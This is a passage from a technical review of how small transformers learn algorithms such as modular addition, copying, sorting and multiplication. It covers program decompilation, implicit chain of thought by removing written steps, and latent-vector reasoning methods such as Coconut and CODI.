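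Later work disputes how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one in every set. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of learned circuits and concludes that the two kinds of attention produce the same algorithm with equivalent representations.

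The two score formulas differ measurably, so the disagreement is partly about how much detail should count when comparing algorithms. On either view the networks learned a general method, but it looks a lot like the band rules for 57 + 68. Each frequency alone is a heuristic that favours a set of candidates, and only the combination gives an exact answer. The same method can therefore be described as a collection of heuristics at one level and as a latent program at another.

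### Turning a trained network into a program

Nanda and colleagues analysed their network largely by hand. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues developed an automatic method, which they call decompilation, after the recovery of source code from compiled software. They wanted to test the conjecture that networks succeed on longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. If the conjecture is right, the networks that succeed should contain such programs.

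The method starts by rewriting the whole network as a program. A vector in a later layer is a sum of contributions that took different routes through the earlier layers, and the program has a separate variable for each route. Most of these variables have one entry per token or per position, so a person can read them. For example, an entry might be the share of the string made up of the letter b. One attention head in the first layer becomes four "select" operations, because it can match tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, or positions with positions.

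The number of routes multiplies with every layer. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a network with one layer and four heads became a program of 56 lines, while a network with four layers and four heads per layer became one of 16,201,616 lines.

The next step prunes the program. The method puts an adjustable gate on each connection. When a gate closes, a constant vector replaces whatever passed through the connection, so the connection no longer carries any information about the input. This is a causal intervention on the network, repeated for every connection at once. Training then adjusts the gates and the constants to minimise

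$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of connections kept}).$$

The first term measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities depart from the original's, and λ sets the penalty for keeping a connection. Raising λ makes the program shorter but less faithful to the original network. The method prunes whole connections between components first and unfolds only what remains, to avoid writing out millions of lines.

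Finally, the method replaces each learned matrix, where possible, with a simple operation from a library, such as "the tokens match" or "one position earlier". This worked for 34% of the select operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs. People have to interpret the rest by looking at which inputs lead to which outputs.

Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of randomly drawn inputs. If the output has several tokens, all of them have to match. Where the network makes a mistake, the program has to make the same mistake to match.

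One study trained small GPT-2-style networks, with one to four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The tests covered 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One of the languages contains all properly nested strings of brackets up to four levels deep. For the formal languages, the network had to indicate after each symbol which symbols could come next under the rule.

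| Tasks | Did the best network succeed on longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, parity, and copying strings with many repeated symbols. The best addition network got only 50% of the sums right at the lengths it had trained on and none at lengths above 100, although a circuit of constant depth can add numbers of any length. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one layer was enough for parity. Here, the best parity network had four layers and scored 94% at the trained lengths, but only 63% above length 100, where guessing would give about 50%.

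### What the extracted programs do

The program for finding the most frequent symbol has three lines, whether it comes from the one-layer or the four-layer network. It averages over all positions to get each symbol's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and turns them into probabilities. In "b a c b b a", b has the largest share, so it gets the highest probability.

The reduction from 16,201,616 lines to three is less impressive than it sounds, because the larger number counts every route through the network, including those that make no difference. It is more significant that such different networks yielded the same program. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks on this task with identical settings but different random starting weights. After pruning, the networks had seven different patterns of connections, but all ten reduced to the same program.

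To copy a string in which no token occurs twice, the network uses two attention steps. Suppose the input is "14 23 6 9".

1. Each position retrieves the token before it. The position of 23 is now labelled 14, the position of 6 is labelled 23, and the position of 9 is labelled 6.
2. To choose the next output, the network looks for the position whose label matches the token it has just written, and copies the token found there. After writing 14, it finds the label 14 at the position of 23, so it writes 23.

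A special rule at the separator makes the program start copying from the first token. The program also has a constant bias toward the end marker, so it stops copying once no other token scores highly. Attention heads that perform the second step are called induction heads, and researchers had already found them in real language models. Theorists had also proposed this same program for copying, but here the method recovered it automatically.

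The program works on strings of any length, but only if every token is unique. In "a b a c", both b and c would have the label a. The program is therefore exact for strings without repeated tokens but only a shortcut for the larger class that allows them. When tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not, one extracted program tracks groups of three tokens instead. With only two symbols and no restriction on repeats, copying did not generalise.

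Sorting works in a similar way. When sorting "10 15 4 9", the network writes 4, then attends to the numbers larger than 4, with the most weight on the smallest of them, and writes 9. When no larger number is left, its attention spreads out, and a later operation turns this pattern into the end marker.

In both tasks the network writes its output one token at a time and uses the last token to find its place. It has no written reasoning steps, but the partly finished answer serves some of the same purpose. In parity the answer is a single token, so there is no partly finished answer to use.

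### Does failure to decompile mean that there is no program?

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the networks, because a network that does not generalise probably has no short program to extract. They accept that the method could also miss a program that exists, and their own results suggest it sometimes does.

The method could not decompile the networks trained on five of the formal languages, even though these networks handled long inputs perfectly. One of the five languages was brackets nested up to three levels deep. The method extracted counting programs for depths of two, four and twelve, and it would be strange if depth three were the exception. The method failed on all five because it has to replace layer normalisation with a linear operation, which changed the networks' answers too much, so the failures are little evidence about whether those networks have a program.

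Networks that did not generalise may also be hard to decompile because the program has to match their answers on lengths up to 150, including the wrong ones, and erratic errors may have no short description. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three. Those three apparently had a compact procedure at the lengths they had trained on, which failed or was replaced by something else on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues still could not decompile the other three, which may have relied on many overlapping heuristics or on a procedure that stops working after the change to layer normalisation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

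Conversely, some networks could be decompiled even though they did not generalise. In the runs with ten different starting points, none of the ten networks trained to decide three interleaved majority votes generalised to the longest inputs, but two could be decompiled.

How short a program is also depends on the programming language. The network that adds modulo 113 can be described in one line using cosines, but in a language built around matching and counting tokens, the same computation would need large tables of numbers.

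A successful decompilation is fairly strong evidence that a network learned a program, but a failed one is weak evidence that it didn't. The accepted programs match their networks on only about 95% of inputs on average, so even they leave some of the networks' behavior unexplained.

### When training on answers produces a shortcut

Sorting and copying suit transformers because each output token needs only a few operations. Problems in which one result feeds into the next are harder. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer network on problems with one to five steps, such as "m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, what is b?" All calculations were modulo 23, and the network had to give the answer immediately.

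When the equations always appeared in the order needed to solve them, the network solved every new problem with up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven. The test set excluded problems that began with the same calculations as a training problem, so the network couldn't simply recall the intermediate results.

Lin and colleagues used causal interventions to find out how the network did this. They changed the first number in a problem and traced which activations carried the effect. The effect reached later equations in later layers. They then changed the numbers in the first two equations while keeping the result of the second the same. The effect faded after the second equation, as it should if the network passes on only the result. In another test, they restricted attention to the six tokens of the current equation, and the network could no longer solve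 the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once attention could reach the previous equation. These results are good evidence for a latent program that computes one step after another, at least for problems of about this length.

When Lin and colleagues trained a new network on problems with the equations in shuffled order, it solved only 43% of five-step problems, even when the test presented the equations in order. Most of its errors were on problems with a variable after a minus sign. It solved 92% of five-step problems with no such variable, 20% of those with one, and 4% of those with two.

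Lin and colleagues explain this with a shortcut in which the network adds up the numbers, keeping the sign in front of each. In the example above, this gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. But if the second equation is z = 11 − m, the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23, while the right answer is still 22. The explanation also fits their finding that the order of the equations in the test made little difference, because a sum of signed numbers doesn't depend on order.

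They conclude that implicit reasoning relies on shortcuts in both networks. The one trained on ordered equations never has to work out which earlier equation a variable refers to, since it is always the previous one. But calling this a shortcut uses the word too loosely, because the network carries out every step of the calculation and has learned a real procedure for a narrow class of problems. The network trained on shuffled equations has learned something worse than a shortcut, because its method often fails on the kind of problem it trained on.

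Small transformers can learn to track variables. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained one on short programs that assign each variable either a number or another variable. Given "x = 4, y = x, z = y", the network has to output 4 as the value of z. The chains were up to four steps long, with irrelevant chains mixed in. The network first guessed among the numbers in the program, then used a heuristic that favoured assignments near the beginning, and finally learned a systematic mechanism for following the chain. The researchers confirmed this mechanism with causal interventions.

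If Wu and colleagues had stopped training early, they would have found only the heuristic. Lin and colleagues' network might also have needed more training, although the weakness remained when they tried more data and other models. Their task combines tracking variables with arithmetic, which probably makes the systematic solution harder to find.

### Looking up one fact after another

Another test of serial computation uses facts instead of sums. A two-hop question such as "Who employs Anna's mother?" requires a model to find the mother and then her employer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models learned to answer in a single forward pass, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. A curriculum reduced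 this data requirement but did not eliminate it. The number of layers needed also grew, linearly with the number of hops, and Yao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why the extra depth is necessary.

This is consistent with the shallow solutions for automata, where merging neighbouring steps makes the required depth grow much more slowly, because merging is easy only when there are few states, as with the carry in addition. For 1,000 people, combining "mother of" with "employer of" would produce a table of 1,000 entries, and every pair of relations would need its own table.

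In a single pass, different layers perform different hops, and each layer has its own weights. Later layers cannot automatically look up a fact that early layers can, so the network may have to learn it twice.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on facts and on conclusions that follow from some of them. The composition task required chaining two facts, and the comparison task required comparing an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. The networks learned both tasks only when training continued long after they had fitted the training data. Wang and colleagues then tested them on facts that had appeared in training but had never been used in a conclusion. The networks could compare such facts but could not chain them. In a comparison, the same layers can retrieve both ages at once, whereas composition requires the second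 fact in later layers, and nothing in training had led the network to store it there.

The composition network therefore has a procedure that can chain two facts in a new combination if each appeared in other combinations during training, but it fails when either fact appeared only on its own. A person who had learned to chain facts probably wouldn't have this problem.

### What carries over to large models

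These experiments show that ordinary training on answers can produce an exact, general procedure inside a transformer, without anyone designing the procedure or supplying its steps. The architecture and training method alone therefore can't justify the claim that language models can only interpolate between memorised examples. That claim would need evidence about what large models learn.

The conditions in these experiments were unusually favourable. Each network had a single task and clean data. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand problems about 10,000 times before it generalised, while developers usually train large models on most of their text only a few times. That text also contains addition in many formats, mixed with everything else the model has to predict. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be reducible to a simple program,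 but that it may contain small programs for particular tasks. The induction heads found in real models are the best reason to expect such small programs.

The negative results don't automatically apply to large models either, since those have more layers and far more varied training data than a 12-layer network trained on equations. But when Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three other large models from 2024 on three-step problems without written steps, variables after minus signs sharply reduced their accuracy too. These models may be using the same shortcut, though nobody looked inside them to check.

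Chance differences between training runs also make the comparison harder. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture and settings to count from one number to another, and only one generalised to the longest inputs. A large model is usually trained only once, so even if small networks often learn a certain program, researchers still have to look for it in that particular model.

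## Training on written steps and then removing them

When training on answers alone fails, researchers can add the intermediate results to the training data. But the resulting procedure may exist only in the text the model writes. Implicit chain of thought is an attempt to move the procedure into the weights, so that the finished model can answer without writing any steps.

### From copying a teacher to deleting steps

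*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the method, which used three networks. A teacher network learned to solve problems by writing steps. As it wrote, its activations formed a grid, with one row for each layer and one column for each token of the steps. Deng and colleagues took one vector from each layer along the diagonal of this grid, inserted these vectors into a student network, and trained the student to give the answer. A third network learned to predict the vectors from the problem alone, so the teacher was no longer needed. Finally, they connected the student to the third network and trained the pair on answers.

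With this method, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, got 96% of five-digit by five-digit multiplications right, compared with 2% after training on answers alone. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, got 10% right. Accuracy also depended heavily on which vectors were used. On four-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small got 100% of validation problems right with vectors from the diagonal. With vectors from the first column, where the teacher has not yet written any step, it got 29.9%, about the same as after training on answers alone.

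The final joint training raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 9.4% to 21.9%. Before this training, Deng and colleagues could translate the vectors into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but afterwards they no longer could. The network therefore did better once it was free to depart from the written procedure.

About six months later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) published a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. A single model first learns to write the steps and then trains on traces that get shorter and shorter. Their trace for 12 × 34 splits the product into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. All numbers have their units first, so the trace is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4". The next version of the trace is "4 + 0 6 3", then "+ 0 6 3", and so on until only the answer is left. The full algorithm is:

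1. Train the model to write the complete steps $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and the answer $y$ for each problem $x$.
2. At training step $t$, calculate how many tokens to remove, $s(t) = \lfloor \Delta\, t/T \rfloor$. Here $T$ is the number of training steps in one pass through the data, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens to remove per pass, which was 8.
3. Add a small random number $o$, drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda o}$. With λ = 4, it is zero about 98% of the time. The rare larger values give the model some early practice with shorter traces.
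4. Delete $n = \min(s(t)+o,\, m)$ tokens from the beginning of the trace, and adjust the weights to reduce $-\log P(y, z_{n+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$.
5. Whenever $s(t)$ goes up, reset the optimiser, because its running averages of past gradients belong to the previous version of the task.
6. Continue training after the last step has gone.

The trace for a nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens, so removing all of them takes about 31 passes through the data.

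| Task | Model | Answers alone | Steps removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 digits | GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 digits | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Mistral's 51% was notable in 2024, when GPT-4 scored 44% without written steps. But the gains are much smaller on word problems than on multiplication, and Phi-3 barely improves. One reason may be that every multiplication trace follows the same template, while the steps in GSM8K differ from problem to problem.

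The method was also fragile. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy collapsed and never fully recovered if Deng and colleagues left out the random number, did not reset the optimiser, removed tokens from the end of the trace, or removed 16 tokens per pass instead of 8. On nine-digit numbers, one run succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random seed. On eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small never learned to work without any of the steps, though it got over 70% of the answers right with some of them removed.

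Huang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a network can keep what it learned from written steps after the steps are removed, but their proof covers only parity. To find out what a network has learned about multiplication, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

### A two-layer network that multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a network on written steps and then removed them. They used the smallest network on which step removal worked, which had two layers with four attention heads each, and trained it from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. After 13 passes through the data, it got all 1,000 test problems right.

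The same network trained on answers alone got less than 1% of the answers completely right, though it got about 81% of the individual digits right. Training for 60 passes made no difference, and neither did using 12 layers with eight heads each. Since the two-layer network can represent a solution, its failure on answers alone must come from the training, not a lack of capacity.

To describe what the network has to compute, number the digits from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units of the two numbers. For each column $k$,

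$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1},$$

$$c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad r_{-1} = 0.$$

The column sum $s_k$ adds up all products of two digits that belong in that column. Adding the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column to the right gives the running sum $\hat{c}_k$. Its last digit is the output digit $c_k$, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

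| Column | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom, the output digits give 408.

With four-digit numbers, the thousands column contains four products, and the carry into it depends on every column to its right. The running sum is convenient to look for because it determines both the output digit and the next carry.

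### What the network computes

Bai and colleagues first replaced one digit of a problem with a random one and measured how much the network's scores for each output digit changed. Changing an input digit can affect a distant output digit through carries. For example, 8331 × 5015 is 41,779,965, while 8332 × 5015 is 41,784,980. The ten-thousands digit goes from 7 to 8 only because of a larger carry. The network trained with step removal had learned such distant effects. In the network trained on answers alone, the middle output digits did not respond properly to the earlier input digits.

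Next, they trained linear probes to read the running sum from the second layer, at the position where the network is about to write each digit. The probes' error was much smaller for the network trained with step removal. This is better evidence than a probe for the carry in addition would be, because a linear probe can't multiply two digits by itself, but it doesn't show that the network uses the running sum. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the other network often gets the middle digits wrong, so its running sums would probably be less accurate too.

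The attention patterns suggest how the network computes the sum. The hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015 depends on three products (3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0) and the carry from the tens. In the first layer, each attention head attends to only two digits at a time. At the position of the second number's hundreds digit, for example, one head attends to the tens digits of both numbers, while another attends to the units digit of the first number and the hundreds digit of the second. The first layer stores information about these pairs at various positions, many of them before the answer. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the relevant pairs.

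Bai and colleagues compare this to saving values in a cache and retrieving them later. They found a similar tree of connections for every output digit. This arrangement also explains how two layers can be enough, since the first can handle many pairs of digits at once and the second only has to collect them.

Attending to two digits does not multiply them. If a head puts a share α of its attention on one digit, its output is approximately

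$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B,$$

where A and B are the vectors for the two digits. But if each pair of digits gives a different point, the feed-forward network that follows can learn which product belongs to which point. With equal attention, 3 and 8 would give the same point as 8 and 3, which does no harm because their products are equal.

The digits themselves form a regular pattern. The network describes a digit n mainly by the six terms

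$$1,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ (-1)^n,$$

a Fourier basis similar to the circles in Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition. The last term separates even digits from odd ones. In the final layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, parallel to it. No such pattern was obvious in the network trained on answers alone.

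The six terms explain a median of 99% of the variance in the final activations and 84% in the vectors for the input digits. Six adjustable coefficients would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers, so the fit is impressive for the final activations but less so for the input vectors.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network computes products of digits and combines them by column. Their main weakness is the lack of a causal intervention, such as copying the running sum from one problem into another.

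### Why training on answers stalls

Bai and colleagues tracked each output digit while training a network on answers alone. The network learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost immediately, and the hundreds later. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. These four still produced gradients, but their error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had not found the connections between distant digits when it got stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help.

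The outer digits are easier because they depend mostly on a few input digits. In 8331 × 5015, the last digits give the units (1 × 5 = 5), and 8000 × 5000 = 40 million, so the leading digit is probably 4. By contrast, the ten-thousands digit is the last digit of 8 + 0 + 15 + 4 = 27, where 4 is the carry. A network that has found three of these four terms may still be far from the right digit, because adding the missing term can change the last digit of the sum to any other digit. As with parity, training therefore gives little reward for a partial solution.

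*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes small transformers that learned to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit from both ends at once. Their progress closely followed the statistical clues in the data.

Written steps help because each token in the trace depends on fewer things. For 8331 × 5015, the trace begins with 8331 × 5 = 41,655, which is much easier to learn than the whole product. When training begins to remove the steps, the network already computes many useful quantities.

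Steps that are too large don't help much. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that learned to split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40. It got the single-digit multiplications and the zeros right, but had to add all the products in one step. It wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269, and its accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0%. The paper attributes this to a lack of depth. That may be wrong, since Bai and colleagues' network combines up to four products and a carry with only two layers.

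### Other sources of the same signal

Bai and colleagues' most important control removes the written steps altogether. They trained the two-layer network on problems and answers, but attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained these readouts to predict the running sum. The quantity to minimise became

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2,$$

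where $z_k^h$ is the estimate from head h for column k, and β sets the weight of this extra term, known as an auxiliary loss. The network reached 99% accuracy. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it worked its way inward until it had learned them all.

The extra term probably works because it rewards partial progress. If the running sum is 27, an estimate of 25 counts as nearly right, but the digit 5 in place of 7 counts as wrong.

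This control shows that a network can learn to multiply without first practising writing out the steps. The auxiliary loss can provide the learning signal that written steps would otherwise provide. Both methods still require someone to know a useful intermediate result and supply it during training, so the control doesn't show that training on answers alone is enough.

A more recent experiment comes closer to showing that. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. They gave it no intermediate results but put a space between neighbouring digits. Three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78%, while a single run without them reached 1%. They also chose the problems so that every possible number of carries was well represented, but this was not enough without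 the spaces.

The likely explanation is that the network predicts each digit at the space before it. That position has no digit to represent, so it can hold the carry. Spaces also give the network more positions to compute with, and Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the two effects.

They also ran the kind of causal intervention that Bai and colleagues' study lacks. They paired problems whose thousands columns had the same or nearly the same sum but received different carries. They then copied the activations at the space before the thousands digit from one problem to the other. In 84% of cases, doing this after the fifth layer changed the output to the digit that the other carry implied. The sixth layer could still have read the original problem at other positions and corrected the digit, so this is good evidence that the network uses the copied value. Because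 the column sums matched, that value could be either the carry or the running sum.

The effect was partial for some other columns, where the network first computes the carry at a neighbouring space. Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one, as expected if the network sometimes gets the carry slightly wrong.

This network wrote the leading digit first, so it had to compute the carries before writing any of the lower digits. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the network wrote the units digit first, which makes the task easier. If it has already written 7 in a column and estimates the running sum at about 26, it could infer that the sum is 27 and the carry is 2.

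Earlier results also show that answer-only training doesn't always fail. Bai and colleagues report that a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by Yang and others (2023) plateaued at 95%. According to Deng and colleagues, that model trained on 50 million examples with a curriculum. In their own 2023 experiments, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 808,000 problems with answers alone. GPT-2 Small reached 29%, GPT-2 Medium 76% and GPT-2 Large 34%. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, like the larger network that stayed under 1% for Bai and colleagues, but it trained on ten times as many examples and had already trained on ordinary text.

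Deng and colleagues also cite work by Shen and others in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, after training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. The figure of under 1% therefore applies to small networks trained from scratch on a modest number of problems of one length and in one format, not to transformers in general.

### Rows in the trace, columns in the network

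Bai and colleagues trained their network on traces that multiply row by row. For 8331 × 5015, the trace starts with 8331 × 5 = 41,655, adds 8331 × 10 = 83,310 to get 124,965, adds nothing for the zero, and then adds 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000. The network's attention instead collects the products that belong to one column. The running sum for the ten-thousands column is 27, which does not appear in the trace.

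The network uses the same products of digits as the written steps but organises them differently. It could hardly have kept the original order, because the trace for a four-digit multiplication has 46 tokens and the network has only two layers. The network trained with the auxiliary loss developed a similar tree of connections, plus one head that attends to all the necessary digits at once. The two kinds of training used quite different intermediate results but led to similar procedures, which suggests that the architecture influences the procedure at least as much as the written steps do.

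*Learning through Internalization* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It applies step removal to finite automata, where the written steps list the states one after another. Even single-layer transformers sometimes learned to give the right result on new inputs, so they evidently don't need to represent every state in the trace.

If networks reorganise the steps anyway, a trace that suits parallel computation might be easier to internalise. Deng and colleagues tested this idea with a trace that merged the partial products in a tree. It did no better than the usual trace. Training on it gave 95% accuracy on nine-digit numbers but failed on eleven-digit ones.

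Bai and colleagues' network probably has a latent program for multiplying four-digit numbers. It trained on only about one in a thousand of the 81 million possible problems, so it can't be using a lookup table for whole problems. It might still make rare mistakes, because 1,000 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%.

Bai and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both trained and tested each network on numbers of a single length, so their results don't show whether the program extends to longer numbers. The tree of connections links particular positions in a four-digit problem. A fifth digit would shift those positions and add new products to most columns, and the network probably could not handle this without further training. In *Learning through Internalization*, models that wrote out their steps succeeded both within and outside the training distribution, but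 the paper's main claim about removing the steps concerns inputs from within it.

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication does not inherently require connections between distant digits. Wei arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and repeatedly applies one local rule, which moves values diagonally and passes carries to the neighbouring cell. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then solved every test problem at lengths up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest in training.

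This supports Wei's claim that the difficulty depends on the layout and the architecture, but the setup made the task much easier. The grid already contains every product of two digits, and training supplied the correct next grid state at each step. The network can also apply its rule as many times as a longer problem requires, which a transformer cannot do in a single forward pass.

Wei trained two-layer transformers on the same grid in the same way, and also let them repeat steps. The transformers learned to predict the next state perfectly on the training problems, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer numbers. Wei attributes this to attention, which spreads differently over a larger grid. Training on correct intermediate steps was therefore not enough for these transformers to learn a rule that works at any length.

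## Replacing written steps with hidden vectors

Once training has removed every written step, the network has to fit the whole calculation into a single forward pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) proposed removing the text but keeping the extra passes. Its method, Coconut, feeds the model's final vector directly back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought.

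With six of these vectors, a 12-layer model can apply up to 7 × 12 = 84 layers in sequence before it answers. A vector can also carry much more information than a single token.

### What the written steps supply

Coconut's training adapts the step removal of Deng and colleagues:

1. Train the model to write out all the steps and the answer.
2. Replace the first step with a fixed number c of vectors, and train the model to write the remaining steps and the answer.
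3. At stage k, replace the first k steps with k × c vectors. Reset the optimiser at each new stage.
4. Continue training after the last written step has gone.

For a problem x with steps $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and answer y, stage k minimises

$$-\log P(r_{k+1}, \dots, r_m, y \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_{kc}),$$

where the h's are the vectors. Training therefore adjusts each vector according to how well it helps to predict the text that is left. As Hao and colleagues stress, nothing requires a vector to encode the step it replaced.

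Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, avoid the stages. One network learns two tasks at once:

1. As the teacher, it learns to write out the steps and the answer.
2. As the student, it feeds back six vectors, each adjusted by a small extra network, and learns to give the answer.
3. At the token just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:", training pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's in every layer.

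The quantity to minimise is

$$\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left|h^l_{\text{teacher}} - h^l_{\text{student}}\right|,$$

where M is the number of layers. The last term treats the teacher's activations as fixed, so only the student's move. Shen and colleagues leave the final step out of the traces, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it, and its activations at the colon would then contain little about the reasoning.

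Both methods use the traces to guide the vectors only indirectly, without specifying what any single vector should hold. Coconut trains its vectors to help predict later text, and CODI trains its vectors to produce the right activations at one token.

Both groups used GPT-2 Small. Besides GSM8K, a common test is ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed to require search. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The correct chain has three to six steps, and there are many dead ends. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, list the published accuracies and add their own figure for CODI on ProsQA:

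| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Steps written out | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| CODI | 43.7% | 81.6% |

Coconut's score on ProsQA attracted the most interest, because it is far above the score with written steps.

### Answers without the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made the models answer after zero to five vectors and compared each answer with the one given after all six. On ProsQA, both models rarely needed any vectors to reach their final answer. On GSM8K, they typically reached it after half to two-thirds of the vectors.

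Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) added a control in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained a model with Coconut's curriculum but replaced the vectors with learned placeholder tokens, so no position could pass its final vector to the next.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors or placeholders removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, vectors or placeholders removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
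| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's advantage on ProsQA comes almost entirely from its curriculum. Models trained on answers alone score about 76%, while models trained with Coconut score about 98% even when they use no hidden vectors at test time. On this task, Coconut is in effect another form of implicit chain of thought.

The vectors do matter on GSM8K, though the drop to 7.7% probably overstates how much. GPT-2 trained on answers alone scores 17% to 19%, more than twice as high, so some of the drop presumably comes from the unfamiliar format. CODI's 25.6% is above that answer-only range, so some of its advantage may come from learning to write the steps with the same weights.

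A network may have several routes to an answer, so the vectors could have affected the answer even if removing them doesn't change it. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran the models on a different problem and copied in activations from the original one. On ProsQA, copying the vectors' activations did nothing to restore the original answer. On GSM8K, copying all of the vectors' activations together restored Coconut's and CODI's original outputs better than copying the question's activations did.

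They also found directions within Coconut's vectors that could change its ProsQA answers when amplified, and they conclude that use of the vectors is a matter of degree. That may be right, but they amplified the directions up to a hundredfold, so the result is weak evidence about how Coconut normally computes its answers.

### Reading steps from the vectors

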